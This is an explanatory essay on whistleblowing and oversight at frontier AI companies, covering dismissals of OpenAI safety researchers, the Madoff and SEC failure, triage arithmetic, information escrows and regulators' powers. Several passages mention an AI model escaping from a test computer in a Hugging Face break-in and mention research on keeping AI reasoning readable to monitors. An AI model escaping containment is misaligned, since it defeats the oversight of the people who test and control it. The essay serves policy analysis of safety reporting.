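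A company's conduct may influence staff more than its policy does. Meta has used an arbitration ruling to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her critical memoir, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Engineers at Meta who read the company's ban on retaliation have probably also heard about the memoir. The Future of Life Institute thinks Meta's treatment of Wynn-Williams undermines an otherwise reasonable policy.

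None of the five companies publishes what happens to its reports, though the institute points out that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens release yearly figures. The campaign AIWI launched with its *AI Companies* asks companies to publish their policies at the first level of openness and their results at the second, such as the number of reports received and resolved. One AI company answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer. Koch would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

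Publishing what happened to past reports would help an insider much more than another page of policy. If a company disclosed that it had received 60 safety concerns, changed something in response to 15 and took a median of nine days to decide, a tester could judge whether a report was worth the risk. England's hospitals publish similar figures about their guardians, which is how outsiders know that staff confidence has fallen. A small AI company might have to combine several years' figures so that nobody could work out who had reported what.

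### Companies that receive more reports

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch tested whether a busy hotline is a sign of a badly run company, as a manager might worry. They compared the number of internal reports at each company with its later legal troubles, using records of well over a million reports from NAVEX, which runs hotlines and case-management systems for many American listed companies.

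Companies whose staff made more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines and settlements. In a 2018 article about the research, Welch and Stubben wrote that companies one standard deviation above the average in their use of their reporting system had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements.

Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, which is surprising because more reports could simply mean more wrongdoing. One explanation is that reports let managers fix problems before anyone sues.

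But the study cannot show that the reports caused the improvement. A company with careful managers may receive more reports because its staff trust them, and face fewer lawsuits because those managers break fewer rules. A careless company that doubled its reports through a poster campaign might then see no benefit. Stubben and Welch could control for things like size and profitability, but researchers cannot randomly assign good managers to companies.

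These companies also differ greatly from frontier AI companies. Many hotline reports concern harassment, pay disputes or theft, which personnel staff know how to handle. The study measured lawsuits and fines, and a model that escapes from a test computer may lead to neither. The finding is still a good reason for an AI company not to treat a rise in reports as bad news.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

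In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

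The researchers described their cases in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Each gave a different account of what had led to the dismissal:

- Korbak had been a point of contact for METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable to human monitors. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that OpenAI told him he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
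- Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

Korbak's account comes from ABC News. The quotation from Balesni and Wang's explanation both appear in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece that Koch (2026) wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. All three support AI whistleblowers, and they present the dismissals as evidence that voluntary oversight fails. They stress that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies committed to working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

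That timing is suggestive but does not prove a motive. A company that is about to give outsiders more access also has a reason to enforce its rules on confidential information. If a researcher did send an evaluator secrets that OpenAI had not agreed to share, the company could fairly object even if the researcher meant well.

Huo reports that the researchers call OpenAI's reasons pretexts and that the company has repeatedly denied this. Outsiders do not have the evidence that would settle the matter, and none of it was public when the dispute broke out. That evidence would include the messages to METR, any rules OpenAI had given Korbak about them, and how the company treated other employees who mishandled similar information. It would support the researchers if staff who never argued about safety had kept their jobs after the same mistake.

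The case exposes a gap in protection, whoever is right. OpenAI's policy protects reports to regulators, the police, legislators and similar public bodies. METR is a private non-profit, so reports to it are not covered, and the policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. SB 53 would not clearly help either, because it protects reports to public authorities and to people inside the company. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator therefore depends on the company's view of how much he may disclose.

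This weakens outside evaluation as an early warning. Evaluators see what a company shows them, and often need an employee to tell them which log to ask for. After the dismissals, a colleague who gets a question from METR may give the shortest safe answer or pass the question to a lawyer. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing with each evaluator on what staff may discuss, and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to the agreement.

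OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that he would give outside researchers the same access as employees. The pilot programme that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators will therefore probably keep depending on helpful insiders for some time.

### Harry Markopolos and the SEC

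A whistleblower who gives up on the company, or never worked there, can go to a public authority. Harry Markopolos did so for more than eight years. He was an analyst at a Boston investment firm that wanted to match the returns of Bernard Madoff, who claimed to make steady profits from shares and options. Markopolos concluded that these returns were impossible and first took his analysis to the SEC in 2000.

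Markopolos's fullest submission, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund Is a Fraud*, listed about 30 warning signs in late 2005. Madoff had reported only seven losing months in more than 14 years, though shares often fell in that time, and his strategy would have needed more options than existed on the exchange. Markopolos thought it highly likely that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. The scheme collapsed in December 2008, when customers' statements showed about $65 billion, most of it fictitious.

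The SEC's inspector general explained the failure in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009). An official in the Boston office had understood Markopolos and vouched for him, but the New York office ran the investigation. Most of the work fell to a lawyer who had joined the SEC 19 months earlier and had never led an investigation. Staff caught Madoff in contradictions but did not follow them up. They were also sceptical of Markopolos because he neither worked for Madoff nor invested with him.

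The SEC's investigators could have checked the warning about Madoff without following the whistleblower's mathematics. Madoff gave them his account number at the clearing house that holds shares for American brokers. One enquiry there would have revealed that he was not making the trades, but nobody enquired. He later told the inspector general that he had expected to be caught when he handed over the number.

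A warning about an AI model can fail in the same way. An official who doesn't understand a tester's argument about why the model escaped could still ask the company to rerun the test in front of an independent engineer. The authority needs enough expertise to know which simple check would settle the question, and the power to require it.

### One real danger in 200 reports

SEC staff also had many other complaints to read. The agency received 24,980 whistleblower tips in the 2024 fiscal year, about 100 per working day. Two people sent more than 14,000 of them, but the rest still came to over 40 a day. The SEC had about 5,000 employees at the time, but most did other work, such as inspecting firms and reviewing company accounts.

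When real dangers are rare, even a fairly good reviewer will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose an office receives 20,000 reports, of which 100 describe a real and grave danger. The reviewer flags 80 percent of those 100 and 10 percent of the other 19,900. That makes 80 correct flags and 1,990 wrong ones, so only about 4 percent of the flags are right.

An expert who flags 90 percent of the real dangers and 1 percent of the others does much better. These numbers are assumptions, and the table is based on the further assumption that readers make their mistakes independently.

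| Who has to flag a report | Real dangers flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reader | 80 | 1,990 | 4% |
| Two ordinary readers, both agreeing | 64 | 199 | 24% |
| One expert | 90 | 199 | 31% |
| An ordinary reader, then an expert | 72 | 20 | 78% |

Most of the expert's advantage comes from raising fewer false alarms. Two ordinary readers who must agree raise no more false alarms than the expert, but they miss 36 real dangers, while the expert misses 10. The pair will also do worse than the table indicates if they share a blind spot. For example, two lawyers with the same training may both dismiss a report because it contains mathematics.

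An office with few experts cannot have them read every report. In the last row, the expert reads only the 2,070 reports that the first reader flagged, but the process misses 28 of the 100 real dangers. The office could instead send the expert any report that either of two ordinary readers flags. The expert would then read about 3,900 reports and catch 86 of the dangers, and about 70 percent of the final flags would be correct. The extra reading is probably justified for dangers that could kill people.

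A warning that is right only 4 percent of the time can still justify a telephone call, because the effort of checking it is small compared with the harm from an incident.

Whistleblowers can also check their concerns with experts before they report them. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets an insider anonymously ask independent technical experts a question without revealing confidential information. If the experts tell her that the behaviour is harmless, she can avoid raising a false alarm, and if they share her worry, she can write a much clearer report.

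### Holding reports until a second person speaks

Two independent insiders can strengthen a warning, just as two independent readers can. But the first to speak takes most of the risk. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a solution in *Information Escrows* (2012). A whistleblower gives her report to a trusted third party, which holds it and forwards it only if other people deposit matching reports. One of their main examples was sexual harassment, where a victim may be unwilling to complain unless she knows she is not the only one.

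Psst.org, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, applies the idea to companies. Workers can leave information in an encrypted "digital safe", and Psst.org's lawyers look for deposits that fit together, so that several people who each know part of a problem could come forward as a group. An escrow might have suited OpenAI's staff before the Hugging Face break-in, when different people held different parts of the warning.

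Waiting for a match can also stop a warning altogether. Suppose five people have seen an alarming test result, and each has a 30 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). If an escrow forwards nothing until two people have deposited reports, the chance that a warning is forwarded falls to 47 percent.

The escrow's safety is meant to make people more willing to report. If it raised each person's chance of making a deposit from 30 to 60 percent, a warning would get out 91 percent of the time. To do better than an ordinary hotline, an escrow with a threshold of two would have to raise that chance from 30 percent to a little over 50 percent, and nobody has shown that AI staff would respond so strongly.

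The other drawback is delay. If the second person takes three weeks to make a deposit, the match comes two weeks after the tester's model has launched. If only one person has seen the result, an escrow that requires a match will never release the report. The tester should therefore be able to set a date on which her report goes out even without a match, or to release it herself if the danger becomes urgent.

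### How an inspection can reveal its source

Anonymity can fail even if the recipient never names the whistleblower. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel modelled an authority, a wrongdoer and a potential whistleblower. The wrongdoer cannot see whether she reports him, but he can see whether the authority investigates, and he threatens to punish her if it does. If the authority investigates after every report and never otherwise, he knows from any investigation that she reported him.

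One proposed response to threats of retaliation is to weaken the link between reports and investigations. The authority should sometimes investigate when nobody has reported anything, and it may have to leave some reports without an immediate response. The wrongdoer then cannot be sure whether an investigation means that someone reported him, so his threats deter fewer people from reporting.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a company believes there is a 10 percent chance that its only tester with access to certain logs has gone to a regulator. Then an inspector arrives.

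| Chance of inspection without a report | Chance of inspection after a report | Company's new estimate that she reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 36% |
| 20% | 60% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% | 18% |

In this case, routine inspections protect the whistleblower better than ignoring some reports does. Raising the inspection rate from 20 to 50 percent halves the company's suspicion of her and still lets the regulator act on every warning. Ignoring 40 percent of reports reduces suspicion by less, and some of those reports may describe an urgent danger. For AI, the regulator should therefore favor frequent inspections, although they cost more and burden companies that have done nothing wrong.

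The inspector also has to behave as if the visit were routine. If he asks for the log of a single test run, everyone who knew about that run becomes a suspect. He could instead ask for all the runs from the past month and find the important one himself. A company's own investigators could do the same by reviewing several projects at once.

### Which offices could stop a release

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek fines, but it does not let the attorney general or the state's Office of Emergency Services block a launch. A warning to either office could lead to a fine months later, or to a phone call that makes the company reconsider.

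Neither office was set up to assess AI models. In their Carnegie study, Ziosi and colleagues treat how to sort incident information as a question California still has to decide, and they urge the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. The later moves of people who worked on the study hint at the competition for staff. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, but another has gone to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. A state office that needs three or four such people has to compete with companies that can offer them shares worth millions.

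New York's RAISE Act sets up an office within the state's financial regulator, but that office too will lack a general power to hold back a model.

The European Union's AI Office is much better equipped. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, though only some of them work on the safety of the most capable models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026. The Commission will normally hear the developer's side before giving such an order, which could easily take longer than a week. It has less influence over a model that an American company uses only internally, even though the company may face its greatest risks there.

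In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model, within days of the model's release, under an export-control directive that cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. This is the clearest example of a government stopping a release. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. A government can evidently act quickly enough to respond to an AI warning.

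The Commerce Department also has some of the necessary expertise through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The center has no regulatory power and relies largely on companies' cooperation, but its engineers could read a tester's logs. Because SB 53 protects reports to federal authorities, a safety employee in California could already take a qualifying warning to the department.

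However, the department did not design its export controls for this purpose. They suit a model that could help a foreign government attack American networks, but it would be a stretch to use them to stop one that might disrupt a few hospitals. The decision also rests with political appointees, who may care more about an AI company's success than about one tester's report. A tester with seven days left would not know whether her warning would reach an engineer at the center or sit in a general inbox.
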